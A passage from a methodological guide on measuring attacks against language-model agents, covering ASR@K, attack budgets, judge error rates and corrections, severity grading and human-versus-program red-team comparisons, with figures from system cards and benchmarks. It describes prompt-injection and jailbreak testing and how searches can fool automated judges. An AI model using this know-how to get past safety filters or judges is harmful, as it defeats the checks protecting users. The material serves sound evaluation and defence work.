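The prediction is too high because most of the successes come from the same ten goals, and reaching a goal a second time does not raise ASR@K. Averaging the probabilities first never underestimates ASR@K, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* flattens as *p* grows. It is exact only if *K* is 1 or every goal is equally hard.

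The ranking of two systems can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. If an update to the agent left every goal at *p* = 0.01, ASR@1 would fall by half, to 1%, while ASR@100 would more than triple, to 63%. Whether the update made the shop safer would depend on who is attacking. VentureBeat, a technology news site, contrasts a phishing campaign that hits millions of users once each with a state attacker who runs thousands of variations against one target. If 1,000 fraudsters each tried one of the shop's goals once, about 21 would succeed against the old agent and about ten against the new one. A single fraudster who wanted one particular refund and had time for 100 attempts would usually do better against the new agent.

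The same pattern appears in real tests. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) covers several of the company's models. In one test, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Claude Opus 5 reasoned at length before acting, 2.68% of the attempts against it succeeded. At that average, the formula predicts at least one success in practically all 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 27.

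In a companion test on agents that operate a computer through its screen, which model looks better depends on whether results are counted by attempt or by scenario. Attacks succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 and only two against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 did worse per attempt. But all five successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, so Fable 5.1 did worse per scenario. Anthropic treats the difference between the attempt rates as noise, which seems right with so few successes.

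So a team has to log results goal by goal. Where the attempts are independent, it needs the number of attempts *n* and successes *c* for each goal. Then it can work out how often a random selection of *K* of those attempts would include at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The average over all the goals is an estimate of ASR@K, for any *K* up to *n*. A goal with two successes in 200 attempts, for example, contributes 0.75 to ASR@100.

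The order of attempts matters for a search program, so the log should record which attempt first reached each goal. ASR@10 is then the share of goals the program reached within ten attempts. Published logs are seldom this detailed. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2 because the existing records were not good enough to re-analyse.

### How reliably one attack works

A single success may come from an attack that works nearly every time or from one that rarely works. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by generating 384 different attacks and sending each one 50 times, word for word. It calls each attack's success rate its *discoverability*.

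Most of the attacks had success rates near zero, but another group succeeded much more often. A team can estimate the average of these rates by trying each attack once, but single tries can't reveal the two groups. Freenor and colleagues also gave a language model pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates, and asked it to improve the attack generator's instructions. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded on a single try and the other had failed.

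The experiment used one model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, as attacker, target and judge. The distribution may well have a different shape in other setups, and the attacker and target probably shared any blind spot the judge had. Fifty repeats is also a small enough sample that an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of almost 6%.

Repeating an attack uses up attempts that could have gone to new ones. Suppose the 100 probabilities from the refund example belong to 100 different emails that all ask for the same refund. A fraudster who sends one randomly chosen email 100 times gets the money 18.6% of the time, compared with 90% for one who sends each email once. A team looking for a first success should therefore vary its attacks, and repeat the ones that work when it needs to know how serious they are.

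The success rate of an individual attack matters again after a repair. If an attack used to work one time in 50, it will fail a single retest 98% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The shop would have to send it about 150 times without a success to be reasonably confident that it now works less often.

### What the budget counts

Freenor and colleagues justify their measure on the grounds that attackers have limited time, money and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The budget could be measured in any of these units, but each favours some methods over others.

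| Unit | Suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target system | Search programs that use an ordinary interface | Practice on other systems, drafts the attacker threw away, the length of each exchange |
| Tokens | AI-assisted generation and long conversations | Human work, price differences between models |
| Computation | Searches that use the weights, fine-tuning, training an attack program | Human work, and whatever runs behind a closed interface |
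| Dollars | Comparisons between people and machines | Changes in prices and pay, tools someone already owns |
| Person-hours | Manual work and the hunt for a targeted weakness | Skill, and preparation before the clock starts |
| Elapsed time | Questions about how long defenders have to react | The number of people or machines working in parallel |

The comparison on Llama 2 changes from row to row. Generation exploitation used 392 responses per goal and GCG used one, so GCG seems to take far less effort when measured by responses judged. But GCG ran the model in each of 500 rounds of optimisation to produce that response, and a count of computation would include them all.

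Set-up work is the easiest kind of effort to overlook. Gray Swan trained its Shade attacker against earlier Claude models, on the same 40 scenarios it would later face, then ran it unchanged against the new models. The count of 200 attempts per scenario excludes that training. Gray Swan then built a second version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and gave it the same 200 attempts. These are the results against two models, tested without filters designed to catch injected instructions.

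| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Second attacker: attempts | Second attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The two attackers had the same number of attempts, but the second succeeded about six times as often against Fable 5.1 and 34 times as often against Opus 5, and the ranking of the two models reversed. The target system partly explains these differences. When a filter detects a request related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1, and every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 rows came through the older model. Even so, a reader who knew only that an attacker had 200 attempts could not tell which set of figures to expect.

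Failed attempts also add effort that is easy to miss. In the bank's invented algorithmic test, the program used an average of ten queries on each goal it reached, but 15 per success when the queries spent on missed goals are included. Attack programs may also discard weak drafts before sending anything, and people do the same in their heads, where it can't be logged.

Person-hours count a novice's hour the same as an expert's. The red team can at least record each tester's experience and report the results by experience level. Pay is a rough substitute for experience, though a skilled hobbyist may work for free.

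Elapsed time matters most for parallel attacks. One hundred machines running for an hour use 100 machine-hours, but the shop's staff have only an hour to notice. Neither machine-hours nor query counts capture this. Anthropic calls its Shade tests "deliberately permissive" because real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact deployment, and because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. ASR@200 is the success rate of an attacker who can make 200 attempts without being stopped. If the shop blocks an address after ten suspicious emails, ASR@10 is closer to what one fraudster with one address could achieve.

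No single unit covers everything, so it makes sense to log several. Logging queries, tokens, machine costs and timestamps automatically takes almost no effort, but people have to write down their own hours, including preparation time.

### Success against cost

With those records, a team can draw a curve of the share of goals reached against the total spent so far. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop pays its testers $200 an hour, while a search program costs $4,000 to set up and little to run.

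| Total spent | Goals the testers reached | Goals the program reached |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 11 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| $5,000 | 17 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| $20,000 | 24 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The testers are far ahead, slightly ahead or well behind, depending on the budget at which the shop stops. Any single row would be accurate for a test with that budget but a poor guide to results at the other two.

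The testers' curve flattens near the end, so another $5,000 spent the same way would probably reach few new goals. The program was still reaching new goals when the money ran out, so its 45% depends heavily on the budget. A buyer who sees only "45%" can't tell whether that is close to the program's limit.

Set-up costs are worth showing separately, with one curve that includes them, for a team starting from nothing, and one that leaves them out, for a team that already has its tools. The shop will already own the program when it tests the next version of its agent. If that version is equally weak, the shop will reach 12 goals with the first $1,000 of running costs, while a team starting from nothing would have to spend $5,000. Real attackers may spend even less, because once someone posts an attack online, others can copy it for free, even if it took a tester three weeks to find.

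Goals that nobody reached have to stay in the calculation, even though the team knows only that they require more effort than the budget allowed. If the team averages effort over the successes alone, a program that reaches five easy goals and gives up on the rest will look efficient.

### System cards at several attempt counts

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for more than one attempt count. For example, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 "in coding environments" succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. These figures, from late 2025, are often quoted.

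In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic uses the counts of 1, 10 and 100 for Agent Red Teaming (ART), a Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the three figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. The coding results come from a separate test with Shade.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
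|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| Shade, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | – | – | 10.0% |
| Shade, coding, standard | 0.7% | – | – | 17.5% |
| Shade, computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | – | – | 0.0% |
| Shade, computer use, standard | 0.7% | – | – | 28.6% |

VentureBeat's own article offers a clue to the mix-up, because it credits Opus 4.5 with a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding over Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 70%. That fits the 10.0% in the card but not the 63.0%. The article also puts the 4.7% in a table beside an 89% for GPT-5 that other testers measured with other methods, although it warns that the developers' attempt counts and success criteria differ.

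The ART figures are for unusually strong attacks. Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest among expert red teamers and kept those that worked on several models, so a 4.7% success rate for one such attack is not the rate for an average attacker's first try.

A large attempt count in a caption doesn't make a success rate an ASR@K either. In a post on defences for its browser agent, Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. But the 1.4% is a share of the individual attacks that the model encountered. If the model encountered all 100 in every environment, an average of 1.4 attacks succeeded per environment. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could then be anything from 1.4%, if every attack worked in those environments and none worked elsewhere, to 100%, if at least one worked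 in each.

The attempt counts had changed by 2026, when Anthropic's September card used a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection and reported the chance of success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

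The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 is almost 50 times the 0.7% for Fable 5.1 at ten attempts a year later, but the attacks come from different collections, so we can't tell from these two numbers how much of the difference is due to the models.

Results for Opus 5 show how much the attacks alone may affect measured rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its July rates on this benchmark as 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15. In September they were 0.4% and 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and began to include answers from the older models that take over when a filter intervenes. A customer who compared the two cards without reading the method would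 think that Opus 5 had become twice as easy to attack.

For Shade, the September card reports the attacker's success rate both by attempt and by scenario. With the stronger attacker, filters that look for injected instructions cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. The filters would stop most one-off attacks, but an attacker with 200 tries would still get through.

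The card also corrects an error in earlier cards, where some runs labeled "without thinking" had the model's reasoning switched on because a default setting had changed. Some older comparisons between the two modes therefore had reasoning on in both. Reasoning can affect results a great deal, as the computer-use results for Opus 4.5 show.

The same model can also look more or less robust depending on whether the attacks are replayed or adaptive. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, with both kinds of attack. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the model largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

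Other developers divide their results differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates attacks typed directly into a chat, which seldom worked, from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which worked more often. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that the companies differed even in the kind of document they publish. Anthropic relied on Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

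Having an outside firm run the same attacks on every company's models removes much of this difficulty. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to that, but the test conditions still differ. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while it reached other companies' models through public interfaces that may include such protections.

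## Judging success in the same way for every method

Two teams can send the same attacks to the same model and report different success rates if they disagree about which attacks worked. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), language models from five companies judged the same 6,840 attempts. The share rated harmful was 66.5% with GPT-6 Astra Pro as the judge and 20.0% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

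### Who decides

Manual red teamers often judge their own attempts, though some exercises add a second reader or a panel. AI-assisted tests rely on a classifier, and search programs rely on a model that grades every attempt. For a targeted attack on an agent, it may be enough to check the system's state, such as whether a payment left the account.

Automated judges began as simple rules. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early jailbreak studies often counted a response as a success unless it began with a phrase from a list of refusals. This rule takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it also counts rambling, useless answers as successes. Other researchers reused filters for toxic language, which can flag a rude but useless reply and miss politely worded dangerous instructions. Recent studies mostly use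 a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with written instructions.

Mu tested six judges against the same human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of another set of 330. Only 73 of those 330 attacks had worked, so a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have agreed with people on 78%. About 35% of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures.

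Checking what an agent did avoids many of these problems, but a model that reads the agent's logs can still misread them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect occurs, not if the agent just reads malicious text. When people audited the two judges that applied this rule, they agreed with 94% and 98% of the verdicts. Every disagreement was a success that the judge had recorded wrongly. Checking the resulting state also can't show whether a reply is insulting or whether weapon instructions are detailed enough to use.

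Using one judge for every method removes disagreements between judges. The comparison is still unfair, however, if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's responses than on another's.

### How judging errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of the target system's real failures that the judge counts as failures. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that the judge counts as failures. A response is a real failure if it is one under the written success criterion, applied without error.

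Suppose an attacker makes one attempt at each goal and the true success rate is α. The judge correctly counts a fraction TPR of the successes, which adds TPR·α to the reported rate. It also counts a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α, so the reported rate will on average be

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the reported rates average 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Given these figures, the judge can have only one combination of false positive and false negative rates for each system.

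| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Systems A and B each produce 50 real failures and 50 acceptable responses. For system A, the judge labels 38 of the real failures and eight of the acceptable responses as failures, a total of 46. For system B, it labels 45 and 15 as failures, a total of 60. System B looks much less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge labels the responses.

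This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance. The judges rarely made such mistakes with other models.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will label about 5.9% of attacks as successful, and roughly five in six of those labels will be wrong.

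### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

α ≈ (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To use it, a team needs responses that people have labelled, including both real failures and acceptable responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. With *n* judged attempts, *m*₁ labelled failures and *m*₀ labelled acceptable responses, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

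√[ ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ] / (TPR − FPR).

Making more attempts shrinks only the first term. When α is small, the last term usually matters more than the middle one, so most of the labels should go to acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each type first, then deciding how to divide the remaining labels.

In one example, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide. This example is favourable because the raw rate equals the false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can only extend upwards.

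The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Suppose the true rate is 50% and people have labelled 100 responses of each type. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, uncertainty from the labelled sample alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the margin is about 34 points.

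Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates on two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was correct 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's true positive rate and false positive rate differed by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates removed most of that bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which relies more on the human labels, got the direction right but put the gap at about 15 points. In such cases, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator with the most pleasing answer.

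The labelled responses also have to resemble the ones in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated judge missed 16.4% of real failures and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses. In the benchmark, the judge flagged 18.65% of the responses to attacks. Applying the formula to these figures gives an impossible true success rate of −42%.

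A negative rate is impossible. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, so its FPR must have been much lower in the benchmark than in the labelled sample. The 859 labelled responses came from 15 prompts and 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight systems. The labelled sample probably contained more hard cases. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat their absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons with a reference system instead.

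*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) proposes a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its recorded successes that are real). This removes false successes but ignores missed ones. The same judge's precision also changes with the true success rate. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 90% when half the attacks work, but 32% when one in 20 does.

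### Why the errors differ between methods

HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, provides a widely used classifier that agreed with people on 90% of 596 responses in Gao's test and 88% of 400 in Mu's. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) found that the classifier was only 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests, which is worse than guessing.

A recorded success can be weak evidence that an attack worked. In one study, researchers ran five kinds of attack, including plain requests, on four open models. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so these results don't measure accuracy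 across all attempts or show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

#### Many attempts

Methods that make many attempts gain most from false positives. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they corrected for precision.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses and its errors are independent. An attacker who fails every time will appear to reach about 63% of the goals after 100 attempts at each, compared with 1% after a single attempt. The correction above doesn't remove this inflation if a team applies one-attempt error rates to ASR@100. When a method makes many attempts per goal, human reviewers should check the goals that the judge counts as reached. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several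 flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

#### Searches that fool the judge

A search program that uses a judge's score as feedback will keep whatever raises the score, including responses that only look harmful. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of the suffix search GCG that uses such feedback. They measured how well the judge JailJudge separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.48 on responses to this attack and 0.64 on responses to ordinary GCG. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the searches went on, so the extra optimisation did not clearly make the responses more harmful.

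Odd inputs can lead to judging errors even without feedback. Chouldechova and colleagues note that meaningless suffixes may lead a model to produce invented or garbled text, which common judges sometimes count as a success. Huang and colleagues filtered out responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, because their judge flagged them.

#### Missed failures

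Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In Gao's test, three small language models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses. Gao then added harmless text around responses that these judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Depending on the judge, at least one such addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses. HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%, but a search that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Stronger judges may do better, since the three language models were small and Gao had not tuned their instructions. A judge with this weakness would underrate any attack that makes the target system refuse politely and then comply.

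Encoded responses can also be hard to judge. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the five large models appeared safer under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues say the judge may have failed to decode some encoded responses, though the models may also have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them.

#### People who judge their own work

A manual tester knows what an attack was supposed to achieve and may be paid or praised for findings. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking before an exercise what incentives and blind spots the participants have. People with nothing to gain also make mistakes. In Gao's study, two annotators disagreed about five of 80 harmful responses, and in two of those cases a refusal at the start of the response had misled one of them.

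#### Separate judges and panels

The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used different judges to guide the search and to decide which attacks succeeded. A fast scorer steered the attacks, and the five-model panel afterwards reviewed every candidate success. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five models rated it harmful.

A panel reduces the influence of one model's quirks, but its members can make the same mistake. For several kinds of request, Schwinn and colleagues found judges that were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Chance can also inflate raw agreement, as *AdversaBench* (2026) points out. If two judges each flag 95% of responses at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero.

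### How serious is a success?

A yes-or-no verdict gives a vague hint and a working weapon the same weight. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI grades severity by scoring the request and the response separately.

Before reading the response, graders score how harmful the request is, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Then they score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the code.

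Graders combine the two scores into a severity level of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help counts as a failure. For example, a working scanner is P2 if the user asked to check their own code and P0 if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't hide a tool by asking for it in three harmless-looking pieces. They also ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester".

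The refund agent needs a different scale because it does the harm itself. The shop could score how much money it lost, how many customers' details leaked and whether staff can reverse the damage. If every team uses the same definitions, a $2,000 refund will get the same level whether a person or a program obtained it.

A shared scale can therefore rank findings of the same type, but it can't be used to work out how many medium findings equal one critical finding, because its levels are ranks, not amounts. For the same reason, a P0 and a P2 don't average to a P1. Severity also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The shop's managers still have to decide for themselves whether a leaked home address is worse than a $2,000 loss.

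### Harms on which people disagree

Stereotyping, unlike a payment to a fraudster, is what Feffer and colleagues call a *dissentive risk*, meaning one whose outcomes are "complex or contested".

People can disagree about technical harms too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), outside experts reviewed requests for dangerous technical information. They largely agreed about biology, nuclear materials and cyberattacks, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has ordinary uses.

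Graders can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. The MLCommons graders scored whether a response treated the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, whether it gave practical help. For most types of harm, the top score on either question made the response a failure. When nine people graded the same 40 responses, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two questions.

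The correction formula assumes that each response has one right label. If 60% of readers find a reply insulting and 40% do not, a majority vote will produce a label, but the minority is not necessarily wrong. A team can measure success against a written policy, or report separate rates for a narrow and a broad definition. If an attack succeeds 12% of the time under the narrow definition and 31% under the broad one, the average of 21.5% is not the success rate under either. The team should also publish how the labellers split, and whether the split differs between groups of people.

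### A judging procedure for the shop

Timm and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, give a good example of how to check an automated judge. They wrote down the criterion with edge cases, had five labellers practise on ten shared responses, and then labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. A second person also labelled 20% of these, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels.

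After these changes, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed 11% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. These misses matter because a jailbreak counts as "universal" on the leaderboard only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not qualify if the judge missed a third of its successes. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four latest models, and judging errors may be part of the reason.

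The check could not catch any mistakes that the judge and the labeller shared, because nobody re-examined the 516 responses on which they agreed. It also could not measure how many successes the judge would miss on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the samples from those models contained no real successes.

The shop can adapt this procedure as follows.

1. **Write the criterion before testing.** It should include borderline cases. For example, the agent might disclose a customer's address with the house number spelled out, which a rule that searches for the exact entry would miss.
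2. **Sample from every method and every version of the agent.** Each sample should include random responses that the judge counted as successes and random ones that it counted as failures.
3. **Have two people label each response independently.** They should see the plain attack goal, the agent's reply and the shop's records, but not the attack, the method or the judge's verdict. A third person resolves disagreements, and the shop keeps the original labels.
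4. **Report TPR and FPR for each method and version.** The shop should include the number of labels behind each rate and check whether the ranking of methods changes when it uses the human labels.

The calculation in step 4 has to allow for how the shop drew the sample. Suppose a search program sends 10,000 emails and the judge flags 400. The shop labels 100 of the flagged emails and finds 80 real successes, then labels 200 of the unflagged ones and finds two. That implies 320 real successes among the 400 and 96 among the other 9,600. The judge's TPR is therefore about 77% and its FPR about 0.8%. But the estimate of 96 missed successes rests on only two cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 340.

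*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to check a ranking. A person labelled 250 responses from four test conditions, with extra cases near the judge's cut-off, where a small change in score reverses the verdict. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones changed the estimated success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points but reversed none of the main comparisons.

The shop also needs an appeals process. A tester may think the judge missed a real disclosure, or an engineer may think a recorded refund was legitimate. Either should be able to send the case, with a written reason, to a reviewer who did not label it. But search programs can't file appeals, so if the shop corrects only the cases people raise, it will add missed successes to the count for manual red teaming but not for other methods. Whenever an appeal shows that the judge misapplied the criterion,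 the shop should recheck similar verdicts for every method.

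## Testing people and programs on the same targets

In the shop's invented test, human testers achieved 24 goals with $20,000, and a program achieved 45 with the same budget. Although the threat model and judge were also the same, these results don't show whether the program was strong or the testers were weak. If the shop runs only the program next year, its managers won't know what the results imply about human attackers. *Calibrating* the two methods means running both on the same targets to learn how much effort with one achieves as much as a given effort with the other.

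Two large sets of results from 2025 come close to such a comparison. People beat the program in one and lost to programs in the other. The results appear to disagree mostly because the studies counted different things.

### Several hundred people against one run

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They held a public contest with more than 500 participants and separately built a search program in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks. The participants and the program both attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates services such as email and Slack. Each scenario combined a model, a defence, an ordinary task for the agent, and a forbidden action that the attacker tried to trigger.

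The contest and the program had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

The 100% result is for all the participants combined. If 300 people each have a 1% chance in some scenario, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time, although almost any one of them would fail. The program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped it a lot, because results varied widely from run to run. Three runs would still give 69% if the program succeeded in the same 20 scenarios every time, but about 97% if it had a 69% chance in every scenario on each run. Extra queries within a run would probably have helped less, since most searches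 levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

Query counts have the same problem. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but that figure leaves out the queries from everyone who tried the scenario and failed, so it makes people look far more efficient than the program. If 300 people send 50 queries each, the group has sent 15,000.

The results for the three individuals are closer to a fair comparison, but they are weak evidence. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios, which could easily be chance. Open contests attract both experts and beginners, and three people who chose to attempt every scenario may not represent either group. The three also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues say the result would have been more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each scenario.

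Participants also had less information than the program. They didn't know that a defence might be present, whereas the program received the confidence scores of the detectors it was trying to evade. Knowing more about a defence can make attacks much more successful. Against a defence called MELON, on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

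The success criteria also differed, because contest participants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the forbidden action, while the program needed only the forbidden action. Nasr and colleagues ignored the user's task when they counted people's successes for their main results, but the participants had still been aiming for the harder goal. Participants also had an advantage, because they could appeal to human judges when the automatic scoring went wrong.

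### What the prizes rewarded

The contest's own tables give the share of submissions that succeeded, so their rates aren't comparable with the program's 69%, which is a share of scenarios.

They are also hard to interpret alone. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues ran one challenge with it and one without it, using the same tasks. They published 30 pairs of success rates, each for one model. The rate was higher with the defence in 17 pairs, lower in ten and the same in three.

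| Defence | Model | Success per submission, no defence | Success per submission, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI Detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |

The defences are unlikely to have made so many agents easier to attack, and the prizes offer a better explanation. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. A successful submission also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used.

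A participant who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep submitting shortened versions of the same prompt. These extra submissions raised the success rate if most of them worked, and lowered it if the participant kept cutting until the prompt failed. People may also have reused a working prompt from the undefended challenge in the defended one. So the success rate partly measures what participants did after their first success, whereas a search program that stops at its first success makes no further attempts.

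### Scripts and manual work on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work at Dreadnode, a security company that runs Crucible, a free public site of hacking challenges. A typical challenge is to extract a secret from a language model. Users can type into a chat page or connect their own code.

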